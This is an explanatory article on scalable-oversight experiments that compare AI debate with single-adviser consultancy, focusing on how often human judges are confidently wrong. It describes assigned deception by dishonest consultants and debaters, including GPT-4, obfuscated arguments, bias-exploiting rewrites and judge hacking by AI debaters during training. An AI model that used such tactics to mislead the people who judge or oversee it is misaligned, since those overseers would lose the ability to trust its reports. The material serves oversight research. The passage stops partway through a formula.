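# How often human judges are confidently wrong in AI debate experiments: one adviser versus two opposing debaters

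## The two protocols and how confident error is measured

AI debate experiments test whether a person, called the judge, can pick the right answer to a question when the only help comes from advisers who know more and may be arguing for a falsehood. In debate, the judge hears two advisers who argue for opposite answers. In consultancy, the judge hears one adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. The advisers can be people or language models, which are AI systems that produce text. Researchers mostly compare the two protocols by how often the judge is right, but accuracy doesn't measure how confident the judge is when wrong. This confidence matters because a judge who is certain of a wrong answer will act on it, while an unsure judge can ask for more help or decline to decide.

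In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sorted the tasks people might give an AI system by how hard they are to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can recognise when others are done well even if they cannot do them, such as a robot's backflip. In the hardest cases, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. For these cases they proposed a game in which two AI agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent said the most useful true things, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treated as something to test in each setting. Dialogue systems in 2018 could not sustain a real argument, so their one experiment used a program as the judge and pixels from images of handwritten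 digits as the statements.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, needed something to compare debate with in tests with human judges and long arguments. They removed one of the two debaters and called the result consultancy. They also changed the 2018 game by assigning the answers, so that exactly one debater always defended the truth, and by letting the judge speak between turns. They dropped the rule that a judge must vote against anyone caught in a lie, because their honest debaters sometimes misread the source and accidentally said false things.

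### One session of each

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, two debaters argue about a short story that they can read and the judge cannot. The judge first reads a question and two possible answers, and writes down an estimate of how likely each is to be right. The debaters, each assigned one answer at random, then write their opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge, debater A and debater B take turns in that order.

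A debater gets 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 may be word-for-word quotation from the story. The software highlights genuine quotations, so the judge can trust their wording, though not that the debater chose them fairly. The judge sees the two speeches only after both have been submitted, because dishonest debaters often take longer to write and the delay would reveal which debater is dishonest.

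On their turns, judges can ask questions, comment on the argument so far, or demand that one side explain something. They also give their current probabilities (for example, 70% for answer A and 30% for answer B), which the debaters can see. Then they either stop or continue for another round, which slightly lowers their score. If they stop, their last probabilities are the verdict, and everyone learns the correct answer.

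In consultancy, as in debate, the judge sees a question with one right answer and one wrong one, reports probabilities, and decides when to stop. But only one expert replies, and this consultant is the only person in the session who has read the story. The consultant argues for an answer chosen at random, with even odds of being right, and the judge does not know whether it is. The consultant's limits are doubled, to 1,500 characters with 500 of quotation, so that a round contains as much text as a round of debate.

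Later experiments kept this outline but changed the details. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as the advisers and fixed every session at three rounds. The judge could ask questions during the session in half of their designs and read a finished transcript in the other half, which they call static. In static consultancy, another language model had asked the questions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared the protocols on factual claims about COVID-19, on which judges already had opinions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose scientific and technical developments that few lay people know about.

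| Experiment | Advisers | Who ends the session | How the judge states confidence | What only the advisers can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People, or GPT-4 | The judge | Probability for each answer, every round | The whole story |
| Khan and colleagues | Several language models | Fixed at three rounds | Probability from 5% to 95% in steps of 5, with no 50% option | The whole story |
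| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Fixed at three rounds | Rating from 0 to 100, before and after | Reference sources, which they cite |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Fixed at three rounds | Rating from 0 to 100, before and after | Nothing |

### Why the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time

Part of the reason is to make the comparison with debate fair. One side in a debate always defends the truth, so the two answers are equally likely before anyone speaks. If consultants were right nine times in ten, a judge could score 90% by always agreeing, without reading anything. When a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends, a judge who always agrees scores 50%, the same as guessing in a debate. Khan and colleagues keep this balance by averaging accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants, then giving the two averages equal weight. They did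 not give each judge exactly equal numbers of both, because a judge who had just agreed with several consultants in a row would start to expect dishonest ones.

The other reason concerns how companies train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict those scores. The first model then learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If people cannot tell a true answer from one that merely sounds true, this process rewards sounding true. Michael and colleagues call consultancy a "worst-case variant" of RLHF because its instructions build in the deception that RLHF might produce unintentionally, for instance as flattery of a user's existing views.

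A real assistant may well be right far more than half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the two protocols using language models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and they concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) favours open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to argue for.

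The measured rate of confident error also depends on how often the consultant lies, which the coin toss sets at about half the sessions. Suppose judges confidently believe a third of all lies and make no confident mistakes with honest consultants. They would then be confidently wrong in about 17% of sessions if the consultant lies in half of them, and in about 3% if the consultant lies in a tenth. Rates from these consultancy experiments are therefore useful for comparison with debate, but not for predicting how often an ordinary chatbot will mislead people.

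### The hidden story

The simplest way to create advisers who know more than the judge is to hide a text from the judge. Researchers call this design information asymmetry, and most of them have used *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Hired writers, many with a background in literature or teaching, read each text in full and wrote questions with four options. One of the easier questions is what a character called Russell fears most. The right answer is being lost and alone, and the wrong ones include losing his mind and living forever.

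Each question then went to two groups. Five people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and another five seconds to answer. Three or five others read the whole text with no time limit. The questions that most of the skimmers got wrong and the careful readers got right form a hard subset, about half the total. The careful readers also marked the most tempting wrong option, the "best distractor". Debate experiments on these questions usually keep that option and the correct answer and drop the other two.

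Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both filtered the hard subset further. They used only science fiction from Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright books, and kept only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly and that a single short passage would not settle. With these questions, the judge's opening estimate lay between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, so any certainty those judges had at the end came from the session. Judges also saw little of the story, since the quotations in one round could reveal at most 1.8% of an average text.

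This design depends heavily on verified quotation. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

The answer key is somewhat noisy. When Pang and colleagues gave hard questions to three new readers with the full text, the majority answer matched the key 89.1% of the time. Michael and colleagues selected questions more strictly and estimate a ceiling of about 92.5%, based on how debaters rated the official answers afterwards. A few of the "confident errors" in these experiments are probably due to bad questions rather than mistakes by the judge.

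Kenton and colleagues call hiding the story from the judge artificial, since a very capable AI system would also reason better than its judge and would not merely have read more. They added tasks in mathematics, logic and science with nothing hidden. On these tasks, judges can ignore the debate and rely on what they already know, which makes it harder to tell where their confidence came from.

### Confidence, calibration and expected calibration error

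In the story experiments, a judge's confidence is the probability the judge gives to the chosen answer. With two options, it should not fall below 50%, because a judge who thought an answer 30% likely would pick the other one. The 0 to 100 ratings in other studies work differently. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 0 means "not at all confident", so a judge who is purely guessing should give a rating near 0, not 50. Rahman and colleagues likewise have a "low" band from 0 to 40. A rating of 90 in these studies may not express the same certainty as a probability of 90% in the story experiments, so counts of "judgments above 90" can't be compared directly.

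Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of all the answers that well-calibrated judges give with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) traces to work by Naeini and colleagues from 2015. To compute it, sort the judgments into bands by confidence. In each band, take the gap between average confidence and the share that were right, ignoring its sign. Then average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of judgments:

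ECE = Σ (judgments in band ÷ all judgments) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

Here is an invented set of 100 judgments in three bands.

| Confidence band | Judgments | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69% | 20 | 60% | 13 | 65% | 5 points |
| 70–89% | 30 | 80% | 27 | 90% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 40 | 80% | 16 points |

The ECE is 0.20 × 5 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.50 × 16 = 12 points, or 0.12. Over all 100 judgments, average confidence is 84% and accuracy is 80%. The difference is only 4 points because underconfidence in the lower bands partly cancels the overconfidence at the top. The ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so the gaps can't cancel.

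ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, which matters a great deal for confident mistakes. Judges who were 12 points underconfident in every band would also have an ECE of 0.12, but would hardly ever be confidently wrong. The weighting can also hide a large gap in a band with few judgments. If the top band held 5 of 100 judgments, with 96% confidence and 60% accuracy, its gap of 36 points would add only 1.8 points to the total. For uses where a large error is harmful, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests looking instead at the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst band.

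Small samples are also a problem. Michael and colleagues divide confidence from 50% to 100% into five bands, each 10 points wide. If a band contains 20 judgments, changing one verdict moves its accuracy by 5 points.

Khan et al. and Rahman et al. report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. A wrong answer at 90% confidence scores 0.81, a right answer at 90% scores 0.01, and any answer at 50% scores 0.25. Confident errors raise the score sharply, but judges can also lower it by getting more answers right, so a better score for debate does not by itself show that judges know better when to doubt themselves.

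### Two rates of confident error

A confident error is a wrong judgment made with confidence at or above a chosen threshold, such as 90%. Even a perfectly calibrated judge, who is wrong one time in ten when 90% sure, makes these errors.

The rate of confident error can be either the share of all judgments that are both confident and wrong, or the share of confident judgments that are wrong. One protocol can have a higher rate than another on the first measure but a lower rate on the second, as these invented counts show.

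| | Protocol X | Protocol Y |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments | 200 | 200 |
| Judgments at 90% confidence or more | 120 | 40 |
| Wrong judgments among those | 12 | 8 |
| Confident errors per 100 judgments | 6 | 4 |
| Errors per 100 confident judgments | 10 | 20 |

Judges under protocol Y are seldom confident, so they are seldom confidently wrong, but when they are confident, they are wrong more often than confident judges under protocol X. Suppose someone acted on every verdict at 90% confidence or above and sent the rest to a slower, more expensive check. Over 200 questions, protocol X would lead to 80 checks and 12 bad decisions among the 120 verdicts acted on, while protocol Y would lead to 160 checks and 8 bad decisions among 40. Which protocol is preferable depends on how much harm a bad decision does compared with the time and money a check takes.

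The share of all judgments that are confidently wrong equals the error rate among confident judgments multiplied by the share of judgments that reached the chosen confidence level. Khan and colleagues report that in static debate, 65% of judgments reached a level of 75%, and 94% of those were right. So 6% of the confident judgments were wrong, which comes to about 4% of all judgments. Without knowing what share of judgments were confident, a reader can use their accuracy to decide how far to trust a confident judge, but not to work out how many confident mistakes a protocol produces.

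## The theoretical case that an opponent reduces confident error

In consultancy, the judge learns whether one adviser can make a convincing case. How much confidence that deserves depends on how often a liar could have done equally well. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer. Suppose that honest consultants make a convincing case 90% of the time and dishonest ones 60% of the time. (All the numbers in this calculation are invented.) Since a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends, the probability that a convincing consultant is honest is

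(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 60%

A judge who reports 90% confidence after a convincing case has confused how often honest consultants are convincing (90%) with how often convincing consultants are honest (60%). Consultants make a convincing case in 75% of sessions, and 40% of those cases are false, so this judge would be confidently wrong in 30% of all sessions. An unconvincing case is better evidence, because only 10% of honest consultants fail to convince, compared with 40% of dishonest ones. After an unconvincing case, the judge should favour the other answer with 80% confidence.

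How often judges are confidently wrong depends on how often a false case convinces them, and a lone consultant can easily keep that rate high by leaving out contrary evidence. Khan and colleagues point out that when a consultant shows no contrary evidence, the judge can hardly tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. The judge can ask, but the answer comes from the same consultant who may be hiding it.

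### Two cases against each other

Now let two debaters argue for opposite answers. Say that a case survives if the judge still finds it convincing at the end, and assume that the survival of one case doesn't affect the survival of the other. If the true case survives with probability t and the false case with probability f, then, when exactly one survives, the odds that it is the true one are

t(1 − f) ÷ f(1 − t)

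With t at 90% and f at 20%, the odds are 36 to 1, or about 97%. If the opponent's rebuttals have no effect and the false case survives 60% of the time, the odds fall to 6 to 1, or about 86%. The table compares both debates with consultancy. It assumes a naive judge who reports 90% confidence whenever exactly one case is convincing. If both cases in a debate survive, or neither does, the judge tosses a coin. In consultancy, the judge picks the other answer, with less confidence, if the consultant fails to convince.

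| | Consultancy | Debate, rebuttals achieve nothing | Debate, rebuttals work |
|---|---|---|---|
| True case convinces | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False case convinces | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Sessions with exactly one convincing case | 75% | 42% | 74% |
| That case is the true one | 60% | 86% | 97% |
| Confident errors per 100 sessions | 30 | 6 | 2 |
| Overall accuracy | 65% | 65% | 85% |

The middle column shows the effect of hearing both sides without rebuttal. Accuracy stays at 65%, but confident errors fall from 30 per 100 sessions to 6. They fall because the judge finds both cases convincing in 54% of sessions, which gives a reason for doubt that the judge in consultancy never gets. Adding rebuttal raises accuracy by 20 points and brings the judge back to a firm verdict in about three sessions out of four.

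Hearing both sides reduces confident errors by correcting a mistake by the judge. A judge who applied Bayes' rule in consultancy would never report more than 80% confidence, so an opponent would have no errors at the 90% level to remove. For this judge, a debate with working rebuttals would instead justify 97% confidence in most sessions.

If true and false cases survive equally often, a lone surviving case is the true one only 50% of the time, so debate gives no information about who is right. The naive judge still makes fewer confident errors than in consultancy. If both kinds of case survive 90% of the time, exactly one case survives in 18% of debates, and the judge is confidently wrong in half of those. That is 9 confident errors per 100 sessions, compared with 45 in consultancy.

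The model assumes that judges become unsure when they hear two good cases, but some people would rather pick a winner. Suppose the judge in the middle column guessed in all 58 undecided sessions per 100 and reported 90% confidence each time. Half the guesses would be wrong, adding 29 confident errors for a total of 35, which is worse than consultancy. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a rebuttal that defeats one case usually strengthens the other, and a judge who cannot follow the subject may be fooled about both.

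Researchers can measure the two gains separately by letting debaters open but not reply. *When does debate help a weak judge?* includes this opening-only debate alongside consultancy, full debate and a condition in which the judge answers alone. The difference between the results of opening-only and full debate is the value of rebuttal. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives some evidence that rebuttal helps, at least when the judge is an AI model. It compared training with one turn (a model's answer), two turns (an answer and a critique) and three turns (an answer, a critique and a reply). Three-turn training with a deliberately weakened judge nearly matched the accuracy of two-turn training with the normal judge.

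False cases can also be made to fail more often without an opponent. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) keeps a single language model as the adviser but counts its arguments as evidence only when they pass checks that a false claim would probably fail. In the paper's example, an organiser reviews a conference schedule that the model says has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and the organiser tests one at random, a faulty schedule fails with a probability of at least 1/J, however persuasive the model is. The organiser rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

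As an invented example, suppose a false claim passes each check half the time and a true one passes 98% of the time, because the reviewer sometimes makes mistakes. If a claim starts at even odds, passing five checks makes it about 97% likely to be true, the same figure as in the debate with working rebuttals. About one true claim in ten fails at least one of the five checks, and adding more checks raises that share. The larger difficulty is that somebody has to know how often a false claim would pass, which is possible for schedules and matrix multiplication but much harder for a question about what a character in a story fears.

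### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

The gap between 60% and 20% in the table represents the 2018 proposal's premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. According to Michael and colleagues, this premise requires that the best strategies for winning leave judges well informed, rather than tricking them, confusing them or dragging the debate out. If that holds, a debater gains nothing from a claim that the opponent can convincingly refute, and training AI systems to win debates should teach them not to make such claims.

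A refutation works only if the honest debater finds the flaw and shows it in the space available, and the judge recognises it. Whether this happens often enough depends on the questions, the debaters and the judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) therefore tries to derive the premise from a mathematical model of debate instead of assuming that it holds in general.

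In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how human judges respond to debate arguments that exploit known weaknesses in human judgment. They used language models to write debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often blamed. They then rewrote the arguments of either the honest or the dishonest side to exploit one of these weaknesses. The rewritten arguments were padded, used professional-sounding jargon, contained logical fallacies, or relied on whatever the judge had heard first. Each of 369 people read a single debate and named the culprit, with a small bonus for being right.

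The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), even though the opponent had a full rebuttal turn. The estimated effect of each trick was between 7 and 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Only 30% of participants could say afterwards which side had used a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants, which fits the idea that people can discount manipulation they notice.

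An average trick would probably have a smaller effect than 8.6 points. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They also barred new evidence from the rebuttals, so an honest debater could not answer a misleading account with a fact the other side had left out, which is the main thing an opponent is supposed to add.

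A second result looks worse for the premise. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The average is about 52%, barely better than chance, so the true case had almost no advantage in these debates. The honest side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the 22-point difference may be due to the order of speaking, to two of the mysteries being easier, or to both.

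### Arguments too long to refute

A sensible, unbiased judge could still be fooled if the honest debater cannot find the flaw in the opponent's argument. The original theory set this possibility aside by assuming perfect play, in which the honest debater always knows which part of a claim to dispute. Irving, Christiano and Amodei supported their proposal with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time and one adviser can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check once someone supplies them. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, which most researchers believe is far larger. The debaters break a disputed claim into smaller ones and pick one of those to dispute, repeating this until the claim is small enough for the judge to check.

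Barnes and Christiano (2020) described the problem of obfuscated arguments, which arises when the honest debater cannot locate the flaw in an opponent's argument. A dishonest debater might present an argument of 200 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, perhaps from a separate line of reasoning, and so knows that some step must be wrong, but each one looks fine. If the honest debater picks a step at random, the chance of finding the flaw is 1 in 200. Otherwise the judge inspects a sound step and concludes that the objection had no merit.

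The dishonest debater may not know where the flaw is either, so questioning will not reveal it. The judge also cannot distrust all long arguments, because some true conclusions need them. When an honest debater says "there is a mistake here somewhere, but I can't find it", the judge hears the same thing a dishonest debater would say about a long argument that is sound.

In the earlier calculation's terms, the false case now survives 99.5% of the time. If the true case still survives 90% of the time, then when only one survives, it is the false one in about 96% of sessions. Only one case survives in roughly one session in ten, but a judge who trusts it is almost always confidently wrong. Here, an opponent makes things worse for a judge who treats being the only surviving case as a sign of truth, even though that sign worked well before.

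In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) responded by changing the opponent's job. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then choose a smaller claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

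In the example with 200 steps, an estimator who cannot find the flaw can give every step a probability of 99.5%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the conclusion no longer looks well supported. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is gains nothing by contesting any one of these estimates. The honest side can therefore win without doing vastly more work than its opponent.

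The drawback of this protection is that an estimator could also take half a point off every step of a sound argument, so a true conclusion that rests on 200 fragile steps would still lose. The method therefore needs stable arguments, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts do not overturn the conclusion. It also needs a prover that can answer the smaller claims correctly, a requirement that Irving considers important in its own right.

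The guarantee was also limited because, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), it ensures only that the estimator has some winning reply to each dishonest strategy the prover might adopt, and that reply may depend on the strategy in a complicated way. The paper's newer protocol gives the honest opponent a fixed procedure that wins with overwhelming probability whatever the prover does. The paper also proves a minimum number of human judgments that any protocol needs to find a flawed claim if it can ask people for verdicts but has no information about how they reach them. The new protocol already meets that minimum, so using fewer judgments would require a theory of how people judge.

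It is unclear how often obfuscated arguments would arise in practice. Irving says that experiments since 2020 have been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". Questions about a short story are a poor test for it, because the honest debater can usually find and quote a passage that exposes the flaw in a false answer.

### Judges with predictable weaknesses

Zhang and colleagues note that formal analyses of debate generally treat human judgments as correct by definition. Real judges make mistakes, which matter for debate if a debater can predict them. A judge who gets 99 kinds of step right and always misjudges the hundredth is 99% reliable on a step chosen at random. But a dishonest debater who has learned which kind the judge gets wrong will steer every debate towards it, and the judge will be wrong every time with no reason to feel less sure than usual.

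This is called judge hacking, and AI debaters have already done it to AI judges during training. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) warn in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and they call urgently for solutions. Protocols that break claims into parts seem especially vulnerable because they give debaters many chances to choose what the judge sees.

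One response is to require arguments that hold up even if some human answers are wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, assumes that people are wrong about some fraction ε of the questions a debate might put to them. It describes a game in which, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, the first can win exactly when there is an argument that would still hold if that fraction of the answers were wrong. A reader objected that nobody can measure ε for the questions that matter most, because there are no known answers to compare the human ones with. Researchers could measure error rates on easier questions and extrapolate, but a debater searching for weak spots would target questions where the extrapolation fails. The institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how debate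 could support a claim that an AI system is safe, still lists good human input as a condition, together with a solution to obfuscated arguments.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose a jury as the remedy. As Carro and colleagues describe the argument, several judges with different weaknesses should be harder to exploit than one, but judges who share a bias would give little protection however many there were. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, most of a three-judge jury is wrong about 10% of the time, and most of a seven-judge jury about 3%. If a debater finds a trick that fools 60% of potential judges, however, it fools most of a three-judge jury 65% of the time and most of a seven-judge jury 71%. Adding judges therefore protects only against tricks that work on a minority of people. It makes tricks that work on most people more effective, and a debater trained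 to win will look for those.

A unanimous verdict from a large jury could therefore be an especially bad confident error, because agreement is normally a reason to trust a verdict. The proposal also doesn't specify how to combine the judges' confidence, whether they should talk before voting, or whether to mix people with AI models. Carro and colleagues tested several such arrangements and found that the jury's diversity mattered more than its size, but their debaters argued for statements fixed in advance. A debater free to choose its claims could search for the ones on which a particular jury is weakest, which Voudouris and colleagues consider the crucial case.

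## The New York University experiment with skilled human persuaders

How much an opposing debater helps a judge depends on how often a false case convinces the judge. In 2023, Michael and colleagues at New York University (NYU) measured how often this happens with human judges and, in most sessions, human advisers. Researchers at NYU had already tested debate twice on the same kind of questions and found no benefit.

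### Two earlier experiments that found no benefit

In the first study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read stories from QuALITY. The writers argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one in up to 500 characters, and picked one to three supporting quotations. The judges were 194 people doing small paid tasks online, who could look through the story themselves for 90 seconds. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, with the quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments.

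Quotations improved the judges' accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. About half the questions had a wrong option that met both of the researchers' criteria for being tempting. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they ignored the arguments, some because they found them too misleading.

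Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had not helped because neither writer had replied to the other. They tested this in a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), in which ten writers added a rebuttal to each argument. They also chose more careful judges, the best 16 of 32 in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment.

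These judges marked their answer and confidence on a seven-point slider, with the midpoint meaning "abstain". Under the first payment scheme, judges could expect to earn the most by abstaining below 60% certainty and using the strongest rating above 70%. Judges were more confident than the researchers expected, so a second scheme raised those thresholds to 75% and 85%. The table gives the results after the rebuttals.

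| Payment scheme | What judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain below 60% | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstain below 60% | Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Abstain below 75% | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Abstain below 75% | Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference under either scheme, though judges who saw them under the first scheme were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right. Under the second scheme, they were slightly less often confidently wrong. The bar for "confident" was lower than in later work, because judges needed to be only 70% or 85% certain to give the strongest rating.

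Michael and colleagues changed the design in three main ways. They hid the story from the judge completely, because a judge who can skim it may learn more that way than from the arguments. They let the judge extend the debate indefinitely, so a debater could never count on having the last word. And they let the judge ask questions. The 2022 experiments compared debate with giving the judge no arguments, while the 2023 experiment compared it with a single adviser who might be lying. Debate could easily be better than one unreliable adviser and still be no better than letting the judge read the story for a few minutes.

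### Participants and results

Nineteen people served as both advisers and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on NYU's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were on the research team, half of whom had also debated competitively, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. NYU paid judges by the hour regardless of their results, but ranked them on a leaderboard. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story.

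In two of the four conditions, GPT-4 replaced the human advisers. It received the full story, its instructions and examples of sessions between people. The judges were human in all four conditions.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions (413 in all) | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
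| New quotation per round, in characters (limit 500) | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| All text per round, in characters (limit 1,500) | 1,319 | 1,004 | 1,188 | 926 |
| ECE of final verdicts | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

With human advisers, judges were right 10 percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). If the two protocols were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. NYU (2023) described the 84% accuracy in debate as "good but not perfect" in slides about the project, and suggested that few easy improvements remained on these questions.

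Judges in human debates also reached their verdicts sooner than judges in consultancies. Michael and colleagues report that debates were 68% as long, measured in rounds. Debaters used more of their allowance in each round, however, and the averages in the table imply that a debate contained about 89% as many characters as a consultancy. Judges did better in debates even though they saw less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8% in consultancies.

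Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quoted more because judges had little reason to trust their unsupported claims. In a debate, even a claim without a quotation gains credibility if the opponent cannot refute it. The theory predicts this effect of rebuttal, but the experiment did not separately test whether it explains the difference in quoting.

With GPT-4 as the adviser, the researchers detected no difference between the protocols, but GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges rated GPT-4 at 1.6 out of 5 for how well it answered the other debater's arguments, and people at 2.5. Because the GPT-4 debaters barely responded to each other, their debates were a weak test of rebuttal.

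### Honest and dishonest consultants

Judges with human consultants were right 74% of the time overall, but they did much better with honest consultants than with dishonest ones. Dishonest consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were honest, as expected from a coin toss, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with the honest ones.

These figures can replace the invented ones in the earlier Bayes' rule calculation. Judges ended up agreeing with about 88% of honest consultants and 40% of dishonest ones. A judge who agreed with a human consultant was therefore right about 69% of the time (88 ÷ (88 + 40)), and one who rejected the consultant's answer was right about 83% of the time. Roughly three quarters of the errors in human consultancy came from believing a dishonest consultant, and the rest from doubting an honest one.

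The pattern reversed with GPT-4: judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 being bad at lying. A judge who caught it in a lie, or got it to give good arguments for the other answer, had strong evidence that it was defending the wrong one. When GPT-4 was honest, the judge had no equally strong evidence of its honesty and could still wonder whether a better question would have exposed a lie.

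The explanation is plausible, but the reversal may be due to chance. With 76 sessions split about evenly, a gap of 13 points amounts to roughly five verdicts. The difference between human and AI liars is much less likely to be chance. Dishonest people fooled judges 40% of the time, and dishonest GPT-4 only 13%. Michael and colleagues add that GPT-4 may deceive poorly partly because it was trained to be helpful and honest. A model with different training might lie much better.

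They also see a trend in the four accuracies. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. If the trend continued, debate would become more valuable as AI systems improved. But neither change is statistically significant on its own. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 12 points larger with people than with GPT-4, with a standard error of about 8 points, so the data are also compatible with no trend. People and GPT-4 also differed in much more than skill, including how much they quoted and how they responded to questions.

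### Calibration

Judges' final confidence matched their accuracy best in human debate, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.11, compared with 0.17 in human consultancy. The paper gives no margin of error for these figures, and ECE tends to be too high in small samples because the accuracy in each confidence band varies by chance. Even if judges were perfectly calibrated, with half of their verdicts above 90% confidence and the rest spread evenly over the lower bands, their ECE would be about 0.05 in 154 sessions and 0.06 in 96. The difference in sample size therefore explains little of the gap between the protocols, but chance could account for a good part of each figure.

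Below 90% confidence, judges in human debate tended to be underconfident, meaning they were right more often than they expected, while judges in human consultancy tended to be overconfident. Above 90%, judges were overconfident in all four conditions, so debate improved calibration mostly when judges had some doubt.

To get enough data for each band, Michael and colleagues based these comparisons on the probabilities judges gave at every turn, not just their final verdicts. A judge who stayed at 95% for four rounds therefore counts four times, and longer sessions count for more. This also made GPT-4 debate look the best calibrated of the four conditions, because its judges spent many turns between 50% and 60%, where calibration was good. On final verdicts, however, their ECE was 0.16.

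### The missing count of confident errors

Michael and colleagues write that debate could remain useful even when it fails to settle a question, as long as judges stay unsure and do not become confidently wrong in ways a debater can exploit. Their paper gives only part of the data needed to check this. In human debate, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were 88% accurate, but the paper does not report how many verdicts reached that level. For consultancy, it reports neither number. Readers therefore cannot compare the two protocols on confident errors per 100 sessions or on errors per 100 confident verdicts.

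Judges were wrong in about 16 of every 100 human debates and 26 of every 100 human consultancies, so they could not have been confidently wrong more often than that.

Another measure in the paper allows a rough estimate of how confident the wrong judges were. Michael and colleagues calculated how far each session moved the judge towards the truth, in bits:

gain = log₂(final probability of the right answer ÷ initial probability of the right answer)

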